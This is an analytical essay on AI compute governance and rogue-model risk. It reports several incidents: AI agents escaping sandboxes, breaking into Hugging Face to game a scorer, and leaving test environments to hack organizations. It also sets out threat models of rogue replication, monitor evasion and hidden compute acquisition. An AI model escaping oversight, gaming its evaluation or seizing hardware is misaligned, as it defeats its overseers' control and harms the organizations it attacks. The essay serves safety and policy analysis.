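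Ansari argues that a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, so the platform's rate limits still matter. But a government with its own data center doesn't need the platform. Signatures are hard to forge, but a deployer running a downloaded model can operate without one unless other services refuse to deal with unsigned software.

Much less powerful opponents can exploit the same weakness. Ansari's ratings cover commercial providers, and platform controls stop working when a customer runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. Someone with a gaming PC can remove an output filter as easily as a government can, but can run far less inference afterward.

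Someone with a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or an account suspension, can still work after retraining as long as someone else operates them. A rogue model that ran its own weights on rented servers would control the software as a deployer does, so it would face few of the controls that work against ordinary users of a hosted model.

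### June 2026: one order, two models

The US government tested this approach on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees but didn't require a general shutdown. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that evening.

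Amazon reportedly prompted these events by giving the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, according to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026). The White House was concerned that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and is in that sense the kind of intermediary that Heim and colleagues describe. But Amazon's report was about a flaw in a known model from a known company, so the episode isn't evidence that a cloud company can discover what its customers run on rented machines.

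Only a few firms had to act, because only a few had the weights. Anthropic sold access to the models itself and through cloud partners such as Google, whose Vertex AI service has special terms for the Fable and Mythos models. Any partner that hosted the models also had to stop offering them, but Anthropic knew who its partners were. Users had received only the models' answers, so they could not run the models through another provider.

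Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 6% of the world's AI computing power, but the order stopped all authorized use of the two models. A control on a closed model has to reach everyone who holds a copy, which may be only a handful of companies, so the share of the world's chips it covers hardly matters.

The same order would have failed with an open-weight model. Moonshot AI could stop offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service, but other companies could keep hosting the copies they had downloaded. A stolen copy of Mythos 5 would have kept running too. The June case also involved a company that obeyed within hours and had a great deal to lose by refusing, so it doesn't show how well the government could deal with someone trying to hide.

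Even under these favorable conditions, the order cut off more people than it targeted. Anthropic said it shut out everyone to make sure it complied, which suggests it couldn't reliably separate foreign nationals from other users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

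It is also unclear how much risk the shutdown removed. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability in question, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. Anthropic's older models remained available, including on Amazon's and Google's clouds. If Anthropic was right, a determined user could have switched models.

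The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department's letter ended the license requirement for exports of the models and for "deemed exports". A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it wasn't immediately clear what changes or assurances led officials to reverse the decision.

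OpenAI was also affected that month. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported on June 29 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier model developers but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

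The legal basis for a permanent system is doubtful. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the executive order behind the framework disclaims mandatory licensing and cites no law that would authorize it. The journal argues that courts would quickly block a licensing system that lacked support from Congress. For now, the government's influence over these releases may depend as much on a few large companies wanting to stay on good terms with it as on its legal powers.

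### Which providers does the law reach?

Under current US export law, a company may need a license to ship advanced chips to China, but it can generally let a Chinese customer use the same chips over the internet. The Commerce Department's export control bureau doesn't consider cloud computing an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). However, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that remote access to controlled technology can count as an export, and that Americans may need a license to support certain activities abroad.

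In 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have gone further, requiring US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify all their foreign customers and report any that trained very large models. The duty to identify customers would have applied to inference as well, since it didn't depend on what the customer ran. A US marketplace like Vast.ai would probably have had to comply too.

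The rule also had a large gap, because it didn't cover American customers. It relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, and Heim and colleagues argued that Congress would probably have to pass new laws to cover domestic customers.

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The duty to identify customers also rested on an older order about cyberattacks, so the department could in theory have completed that part separately, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That would be much weaker than the 2024 proposal.

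The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licenses to send advanced chips to most of the world, with easier terms for large cloud companies that kept most of their capacity in the United States and allied countries. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, while exempting open-weight models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The order against Anthropic a year later was stricter in one respect, because it restricted the use of a model even by people who never received its weights.

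The Remote Access Security Act is the main attempt to extend export law to rented chips. It would let the export control bureau regulate a foreign person's remote use of controlled hardware through the internet or a cloud service. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate, where an earlier version had stalled, had still not voted on it at the end of July.

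The bill regulates access to hardware, so it could apply to a chip no matter who owns it. The bureau would decide which chips, countries and uses to restrict, so the bill's reach would depend on later rules. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. That definition could determine whether the bill covers small hosts and marketplaces or only conventional clouds.

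Other laws bind developers instead of hosts. The EU AI Act places extra duties on the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier developer, and New York has passed a similar law. Ansari finds that the EU threshold, like the one in the revoked US order, does not count computing used for inference. The amount of inference that customers run on a neocloud's servers therefore does not by itself create duties for the neocloud under these rules.

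| Tier | US export law now | With the Remote Access Security Act | EU and state laws on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Covers chips they send abroad, but generally not remote rental | Could cover foreign customers | Cover them only for models they develop |
| Neoclouds | Same | Could cover foreign customers | Seldom apply |
| GPU marketplaces | Same, for the chips' owners | Could cover foreign renters, depending on the definition | Don't apply |
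| Decentralized networks | Same, for the chips' owners | Could cover foreign renters, but no company screens them | Don't apply |
| Consumer hardware used by its owner | Covers sales of some chips abroad | Wouldn't apply | Don't apply |

The practical difference between tiers is larger than the columns suggest. A hyperscaler has lawyers, a compliance department and a business to protect. A provider on Akash might break a future rule without knowing who its tenant was, and the government would have to pursue each provider separately.

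None of these measures was written for a rogue model. The developer might have to report that it had lost control of the model, but by then the developer could no longer stop copies running elsewhere. If the model rented servers in the name of an American company, the restrictions on foreign customers wouldn't apply. The cloud company could still close the account under its terms of service, and probably would if officials told it which one, but that account would be hard to find if the model ran on bare metal servers.

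## Are the largest clouds harder for a rogue model to misuse than smaller ones?

The largest clouds are probably harder for a rogue model to misuse if it has to break in, because they have the staff and money to avoid the basic security weaknesses found in many smaller clouds. But the best-documented case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes began inside OpenAI, one of the best-funded AI companies, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had broken into another company.

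Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to that incident with a warning. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that he described neoclouds as having limited cybersecurity and predicted that the next AI agents to go rogue successfully will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their defenses and asked companies with strong security models to help. There is now some evidence on how secure neoclouds are, but his claim about what a rogue model would do with one is still a forecast.

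### What did testers find at 25 neoclouds?

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran from April to July 2026. The firm thoroughly tested 32 clusters (groups of linked servers) from 25 providers, and tested other providers more lightly. The testers mostly worked as ordinary customers. They compared the software on the rented machines with the oldest versions that are still safe, and checked whether the settings isolated customers from one another. They also interviewed providers and their customers about how the systems were designed.

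The testers looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some of them for more than three years. Providers could therefore have fixed these problems before the tests began. The failures were of several kinds:

| Kind of failure | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| Software without the latest security fixes | Whatever the known flaw affects |
| Weak separation between customers on one server | Control of the server and of other customers' work |
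| Wrongly configured networks or storage | Names of other customers' machines, and sometimes their data |
| Monitoring systems that all customers share | Other customers' activity |

One provider's monitoring system let the testers see usage data for every other customer, including banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. At another provider, several weaknesses together let one customer run commands on another's machines, which the testers confirmed by breaking into a second account of their own. A company that serves open-weight models to the public used the same infrastructure, so an intruder could have read its users' prompts and perhaps changed the answers.

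Most of these failures leak information, which alone would not give a rogue model anywhere to run. The model would need to take control of machines with AI chips and keep that control without the owner or the paying customer noticing. The tests don't show how long an intruder could do this. But the monitoring data from one provider showed that many customers' GPUs were idle, and unauthorized work on an idle chip is less likely to disturb anyone.

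A second layer of protection often limited the damage. At several providers, the testers escaped a container but were still inside a virtual machine, which separated them from other customers. They didn't try to get further. Nanos and colleagues recommend designing every system with two layers, so that no single mistake exposes another customer. They also advise providers to keep customers away from the equipment that manages servers and to install security updates faster. Only a handful of the neoclouds they tested tracked new security bulletins automatically, and most of the others updated their software at most once a month.

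The providers fixed the problems within 90 days, though in some cases only after SemiAnalysis contacted their customers and investors. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily such weaknesses arise than of which neoclouds are vulnerable today.

They may not represent neoclouds as a whole, since SemiAnalysis could thoroughly test only providers that gave it a cluster, and those that refuse may have more to hide. On the other hand, a cluster set up for a test may be worse than the provider's usual product. One provider blamed a missing safeguard on the rush to get the machines ready. SemiAnalysis also benefits from striking results, because it sells research to the industry and used the article to promote its security tool and forthcoming ratings of cloud companies.

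### Do hyperscalers do better?

The same project includes results for one hyperscaler, Microsoft Azure. Azure passed four checks for outdated software that an unnamed, low-rated provider failed. But its Nvidia driver was older than the minimum safe version, a problem that CoreWeave apparently didn't have. A few version checks on one hyperscaler can't show whether hyperscalers are safer in general, and they don't test how well a company watches for intruders.

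Bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report security flaws, give a rough idea of how much effort companies put into security. Microsoft and Google offer top rewards of more than $100,000. Nanos and colleagues consider Amazon and Oracle stingy by comparison, but both at least publish rules that protect people who report flaws. Together is the only neocloud they know of that runs a paid program. No other neocloud offers more than a contact address.

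Size should help with security, because much of the cost is fixed. A security team that costs Google $1 for each of its 5 million H100e would cost $100 per H100e at a neocloud with 50,000. The neocloud will probably hire a smaller team, even though its customers' data and model weights may be just as valuable.

Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list recent breaches at smaller companies, including Lightning AI, which rents out AI computing, and Fireworks, which hosts models. The Fireworks breach affected its customers Cursor, Notion and Uber. The article links the attacks on neoclouds and model hosts to Anthropic's efforts to stop others from training models on Claude's answers. That suggests the attackers were people trying to get around Anthropic's restrictions, not rogue models looking for chips.

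The choice of cloud may matter less than it seems for the largest customers. A cloud company can protect its buildings, networks and management systems, but a frontier lab that rents bare metal has to notice for itself if one of its models misuses the servers.

### July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's research infrastructure broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and the other was a more persistent model meant only for internal research. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and had placed the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and each other.

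The test, called ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and some are probably impossible. Instead of giving up, agents misused an internal server that was supposed only to supply software. They left messages for one another on it and used it to reach the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several points at which it might have stopped them:

| Date | What happened |
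|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the test but advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. |
| July 5 | Staff found that someone had gained administrator access to the software server, and took it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after rebuilding the server. |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. |
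| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began to contain them. |

The agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first commands on a Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several clusters. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on July 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasizes that OpenAI, a far larger company, didn't know its agents were responsible until a week later. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since victims have more reason to notice an attack than the company it comes from. Still, OpenAI controlled the software that ran the agents and could read their reasoning, which a company renting out bare metal servers can't do.

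Three researchers from the safety group Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the test answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

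This is weak support for Sutskever's forecast, because the agents weren't trying to get more chips. But on July 19, agents gained administrator control of a cluster on a managed cloud service that OpenAI used. With that much control, they could start programs of their own, though they didn't necessarily control the chips that ran the models. The METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover the later break-in, so the only detailed account of it is OpenAI's.

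The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a smaller cloud company, and used it to relay requests and run code during the attack. OpenAI's list of the uses it observed doesn't include running copies of the model. Modal says the agents didn't compromise its platform or the barriers between its customers, so this part of the incident is evidence about the customer's security more than Modal's.

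*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out of a test environment and breaking into other systems, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. The agents' commands reached other companies' machines, but the models were still running under OpenAI's control, so OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. It reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work using the internal model's family, but it found a rarely used version still running and shut that down on July 29.

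Like OpenAI, Anthropic had missed such behavior by its models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic checked its records after the attack became public and found that several Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and hacked three organizations, in incidents going back to April. One of the models had tried to access money without permission.

This activity can also go unnoticed in a large fleet because it would use such a small share of the chips. By the earlier estimate for Ergo, five servers with eight H200s each could run 1,200 agents. OpenAI's models and long tasks may need far more hardware per agent, but even at 50 times as much, the agents would have used about 2,000 H100e. That is roughly 0.1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, too little to notice in the company's total chip use.

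### Could a model deploy itself inside an AI company?

METR had studied a similar danger before the attack. Its report, published in May 2026, examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR also reviewed private information on how the companies used and monitored these models. Of the four, Google and Meta are hyperscalers.

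METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Agents can have an ordinary motive for seeking more computing power, because developers usually limit how much they have and reward them for finishing their tasks. Robert Wiblin, who discussed the findings on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to use an older OpenAI model through an account that had no credit left. Opus searched online for a free model and used that instead. METR found that agents often deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks,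 but it knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

METR also tested the defenses by having one of its researchers spend three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but was able to plan in private. Anthropic would have caught the plan almost at once if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they had to do their hardest reasoning in text that a monitor could read and were worse than people at stealth.

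The July attack fits these conclusions, but it also shows how much they depend on someone investigating. OpenAI shut the agents down within days of recognizing the problem. Before that, about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages for days, and OpenAI had not kept the tests shut down after either the alert in June or the break-in discovered on July 5.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This looks like a large improvement, though OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security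 controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Such monitoring also works only if the company running the model cooperates. If a rogue model ran its own weights on stolen or rented servers, nobody would be reading its reasoning, even if the servers belonged to Google. Monitoring can fail too if a model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, a risk MindStudio raises about some newer designs.

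The law doesn't fully cover internal models either. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them and report serious incidents. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with the model that drove most of the attack.

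### Fewer targets, with more chips behind each

When fewer companies own the hardware, a rogue model has fewer places to attack, but each successful attack could give it far more hardware. Suppose that one large company owns 5 million H100e, about as much as Google, and that 100 neoclouds own 50,000 each. If the model has a 1% chance of taking over any one company's fleet, the expected loss is 50,000 H100e from the large company and the same from the 100 neoclouds combined.

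The chance of getting any foothold is very different. For the large company it is 1%. For the neoclouds, if each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%

If better defenses cut the large company's risk to 0.1%, its expected loss would fall to 5,000 H100e. Concentration would then be safer on average and much safer against a model that needed only a few servers. But it would leave a small chance of a disaster that no single neocloud is large enough to cause.

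Real break-ins wouldn't be independent. Many neoclouds use the same Nvidia and open-source software, so one newly discovered flaw could expose dozens of them. The chance of a rogue model finding any way in would then be lower than 63%, but a model that did get in would be more likely to get into several neoclouds.

A model is also unlikely to capture an entire fleet. Large clouds divide their hardware among many regions and clusters, and the agents at OpenAI gained administrator control of only one cluster. The most dangerous failures would be in systems that can change the whole fleet. Nanos and colleagues report that the top cloud providers install security updates with the same system they use to set up new clusters. This lets them fix flaws quickly, but an intruder who gained control of such a system might reach many machines.

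METR's study didn't cover neoclouds, and SemiAnalysis's tests didn't measure how quickly providers notice an intruder, so neither provides enough data to compare large clouds with smaller ones. The most useful figures would be the chance of a break-in at each type of company, the share of its chips that one break-in exposes, and the time until someone notices.

A controlled exercise could measure the last of these. With permission from a few senior managers, testers could run a harmless open-weight model on some of a company's chips without telling its security team, and count the days until someone stopped it. They could repeat this at hyperscalers and neoclouds, using the same number of chips at each. A second version on rented bare metal would show whether the customer or the cloud company noticed first.

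## How much capacity could a rogue model find despite controls on the largest firms?

Even if controls worked perfectly at all five hyperscalers, they would leave about 5.8 million H100e uncovered, based on end-of-2025 figures. A rogue model would need less than 0.2% of that to reach 10,000 H100e, METR's benchmark for a large rogue population. Nobody has measured how much of the uncovered capacity a hidden customer or an intruder could get, so every estimate rests partly on guesses. The more plausible guesses are that a rogue model could get between several thousand and several tens of thousands of H100e. Researchers disagree about how much harm it could do with that capacity.

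### METR's account of rogue replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) describes how a rogue model could multiply. First, the model's weights leave its developer's control through theft, open publication or the model's own actions. Rogue copies then earn money, spend it on hardware and run more copies. If they can also keep the authorities from shutting them down, their number grows.

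Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents earning money and acquiring hardware. They estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To get hardware, the agents could probably pass basic identity checks by acting through companies. They could also buy gaming cards, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the world's inference capacity at the time.

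An income of that size would be enough for METR's benchmark, since 10,000 H100s cost about $175 million a year at $2 an hour per chip. By the earlier estimate for a busy server, those chips could run about 320,000 agents on Ergo if the agents' conversations were short, or 6,400 if each agent needed 50 times as much hardware.

Each agent would have to earn very little to cover its computing costs. A server with eight H200s costs $16 an hour and runs 256 agents, which is about 6 cents an hour for each. If each agent needed 50 times as much hardware, it would cost about $3 an hour. Finding work that pays even this much would be harder, because anyone else can rent the same server and run the same open-weight model. Competition should push the price of ordinary online work down toward the cost of the computing. Crime would be competitive too, since human criminals can use the same model. A rogue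 model would do best if it were more capable than any model its competitors could use.

METR also thought it would be impractical for authorities to shut down a network of small, well-hidden clusters. CoreWeave's fleet uses about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, so 10,000 H100e would draw about 11 megawatts, enough to stand out at a single site. If the hardware were spread over 300 sites, each would draw about as much power as 30 American homes. But the sites would need people to install and repair the machines, and any of those people could go to the police.

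The three METR researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would reach 10,000 H100e. Their threat model describes how agents could apparently reach that scale, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that they will.

Much of this was speculation in 2024, but there is now evidence for some of it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that language models can now hack and copy themselves without human help. The smaller ones need only one or two data center GPUs, though the most capable models may need far more hardware. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. A 2026 METR study found that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments on their developers' hardware.

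Leading models have grown since METR wrote, so a rogue copy of one now needs a larger group of linked chips. This makes suitable capacity harder to find. In late 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest open-weight models, and its weights take up about 200 gigabytes at four bits each. Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes.

### From market shares to reachable chips

A simple formula connects the covered share to what a rogue model could find:

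reachable capacity = a × (1 − c) × S + e × c × S

Here S is the world's stock of AI chips in H100e, c is the covered share, a is the fraction of uncovered capacity that the model can obtain by renting, buying or hacking, and e is the leakage rate, the fraction of covered capacity that it can use without detection.

With S at 20 million and c at 71%, uncovered firms hold 5.8 million H100e and covered firms hold 14.2 million. If the model can obtain 1% of the uncovered capacity and 0.1% of the covered capacity leaks, it gets:

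0.01 × 5.8 million + 0.001 × 14.2 million = 58,000 + 14,200 = 72,200 H100e

That is seven times METR's benchmark, but only 0.36% of the world's stock. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | From uncovered firms | From covered firms | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58,000 | 14,200 | 72,200 |
| Obtainable fraction 0.1% | 5,800 | 14,200 | 20,000 |
| Obtainable fraction 10% | 580,000 | 14,200 | 594,200 |
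| Leakage 0.01% | 58,000 | 1,420 | 59,420 |
| Leakage 1% | 58,000 | 142,000 | 200,000 |
| Covered share 60% | 80,000 | 12,000 | 92,000 |
| Covered share 90% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 38,000 |
| World stock 40 million | 116,000 | 28,400 | 144,400 |

The obtainable fraction affects the total most. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers the total to 20,000 H100e, the same result as extending the controls to every chip in the world. This fraction also has the least evidence behind it of any input, whereas estimates of the hyperscalers' share differ by only a few percentage points.

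If 0.1% of covered firms' capacity leaked to a rogue model, the model would have more than 10,000 H100e even without any uncovered chips. To keep the total below METR's benchmark at today's covered share, a government would have to limit leakage from both groups, for example to 0.1% of uncovered capacity and 0.02% of covered capacity.

Each additional percentage point of coverage removes about 1,800 H100e from the total. Adding CoreWeave and SpaceX would raise the covered share to 78% and lower the total to about 60,000. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the formula counts all uncovered chips as equally easy to get, and a rogue model would have trouble hiding at a large public company with a few well-known customers. If the model could never have used CoreWeave's or SpaceX's chips, covering them would raise the covered share a lot but make its search barely harder, and the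 58,000 would just be 1.3% of a smaller pool.

### Which of those chips could it really get?

One percent may be too high an estimate for a model that has to rent. Chinese companies' legal purchases, CoreWeave and SpaceX account for about 2.5 million of the uncovered H100e. If neoclouds own half of the remaining 3.3 million, and customers have reserved 80% of that half under long contracts, about 330,000 H100e would be open to a new renter at any one time. A rogue model with 58,000 would be renting more than a sixth of them and spending about $1 billion a year, equal to a fifth of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Its demand would raise prices, and providers would want to know who the customer was.

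If the model instead rented 1% of the open capacity, it would get 3,300 H100e from that source. Leakage from the hyperscalers would then supply four-fifths of its 17,500 H100e, so the hyperscalers' vigilance would matter more than the existence of chips outside the controls.

Long contracts don't prevent theft, however. A chip reserved for three years is off the rental market, but an intruder can still use it while it's idle, and SemiAnalysis' testers saw many idle GPUs at one neocloud. An intruder can also use idle chips in the clusters of national laboratories and private businesses. US rules don't reach most of the chips in China, but a rogue model would still need a host there, and the Chinese government would have its own reasons to shut it down.

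Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much capacity people can hide. Epoch AI's estimate of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025 equals 5% to 28% of the uncovered capacity at the end of that period. Buyers using intermediaries have therefore obtained far more than 1% despite a law meant to stop them. But they had human staff, plenty of money and somewhere beyond US jurisdiction to put the chips. They also had to deceive the seller only until delivery, whereas a renter has to go unnoticed for as long as it uses the chips.

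The 0.1% leakage rate is no more certain. By the earlier rough estimate, the agents in the July attack used about 0.1% of OpenAI's capacity, and OpenAI took days to recognize what they were doing. The formula assumes that the leaked chips are in use all the time, which is harder than going unrecognized for days. At 14,200 H100e, the model would need constant use of about 1,800 eight-chip servers. METR doubted in 2026 that agents could hide a large deployment inside an AI company from an active investigation, so the model would probably need many small deployments in different places.

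Chip makers had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but probably only 12 to 16 million were running, which would cut the total of 72,200 H100e to between 43,000 and 58,000. That total also leaves out gaming cards. Cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory that owners might rent out could add 4,500 to 45,000 H100e, mostly for small models.

Measuring capacity by peak arithmetic speed also overstates what a rogue model could do with the remaining chips. About 4,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 10,000 ordinary H100s both count as 10,000 H100e, but by Li's measure the GB300s have ten times the capacity on agent work. Thirty thousand RTX 4090s in people's homes also count as 10,000 H100e, but they can run a large model only very slowly. Hyperscalers get most of the newest systems, so a rogue model using whatever it could find would usually have weaker hardware.

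### Is a small share enough?

METR's benchmark of 10,000 H100e was a larger share of the world's computing power in November 2024 than it is now. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in 2025, the annual rate Li found for a slightly later period, it was about 7.7 million H100e when METR wrote. The benchmark would then have fallen from 0.13% of the stock to 0.05% a year later. A rogue population that stayed at a fixed size would make up a shrinking share of all AI activity.

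*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, measures risk by the share of AI labor that is uncooperative. It sets the "high risk" threshold at 10%, a level it describes as somewhat arbitrary. Labor and chips aren't the same thing, but 10% of the chips at the end of 2025 would be 2 million H100e, which is more than OpenAI was using and far more than in any of the cases in the table.

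On this view, lawful AI would outcompete a rogue model. OpenAI alone used about 24 times the 72,200 H100e in the main calculation. Developers would keep training better models, and companies could use them to find and fix the weaknesses that a rogue model relied on. A stolen frontier model that didn't improve would also soon be no better than one anybody could download, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

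To stay ahead, a rogue model would have to train a successor. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s most of a year, even in one well-connected cluster. It would take much longer if the chips were spread across hundreds of hidden sites with slow links between them. More hardware would shorten the run but make the model easier to find.

The argument is convincing for a long contest over money and technical progress, but less so for harm that takes little computing power. The agents in the July attack may have needed only 40 to 2,000 H100e. Most of the world's other AI chips were being used for advertising, chatbots and research, so they didn't help stop the attack. A defender's larger share of computing power helps only if the defender uses it for defense and knows what to look for.

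A rogue model that improves quickly might not stay small. *What if Agent 4 breaks out* compares several fictional accounts of advanced AI, which differ on this point. In one, a rogue AI called Clippy acquires enormous computing resources after its escape. In another, the important improvements happen inside the developer, so the AI avoids the limits that an escaped model would face. A third assumes that shortages of data and computing power delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the AI 2027 scenario, the last and most capable model is much smaller than the one before it. These stories aren't evidence about real systems, but they show that the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much ability depends on hardware. A rogue model with 0.36% of the world's chips is in a weak position if ability depends mostly on the quantity of hardware, but that percentage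 matters little if better algorithms can replace most of the hardware.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls each year, partly because models are becoming more efficient, and these models can run on the same chips. A rogue group with a constant 10,000 H100e could therefore do more each year, even as its share of total capacity fell.

A slowdown in lawful AI development would also help a rogue model, because its competitors would stop pulling ahead. Governments able to agree on a slowdown could presumably also agree to restrict the chips a rogue model needs. But the slowdown might be easier to enforce, since it involves a few companies whose locations are known.

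### Amodei's warning about a swarm

How much a rogue model could do became a public dispute on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that agents as badly behaved as those in the July attack, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

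Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And the July attack was a warning for the whole industry, since other companies, including Anthropic, had seen similar but less serious incidents.

The essay proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Because these steps apply to the companies that create dangerous models, they would do little about a model that had already escaped their control.

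In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that today's most capable models need massive data centers and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He considers a takeover unlikely anytime soon.

That is true of serving a model to millions of people, but running one copy takes much less hardware. Closed developers don't publish the size of their best models, but even a model with 10 trillion weights would take up 5,000 gigabytes at four bits per weight, which fits on five servers with eight H200s each. If only a tenth of the uncovered capacity were in suitable servers, there would still be more than 70,000 such servers. Thickstun's argument is stronger for ordinary computers, which make up most of the internet and can't run such a model.

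Hijacked computers in a botnet can relay traffic or take part in attacks while the model that directs them runs somewhere else. A swarm could therefore control millions of machines from a few thousand AI chips, and the number of computers it had taken over would be a poor measure of how much inference it could do.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, described to Ortutay how an AI system might move to a cloud provider's hardware, where its developer could no longer switch it off. The AI would either pay for the service itself or use capacity a customer was paying for, without the customer's knowledge. These cases correspond to renting and hacking in the formula. Aguirre may go too far in saying that nobody could unplug such a system, because the provider could do so once it discovered which customer to disconnect.

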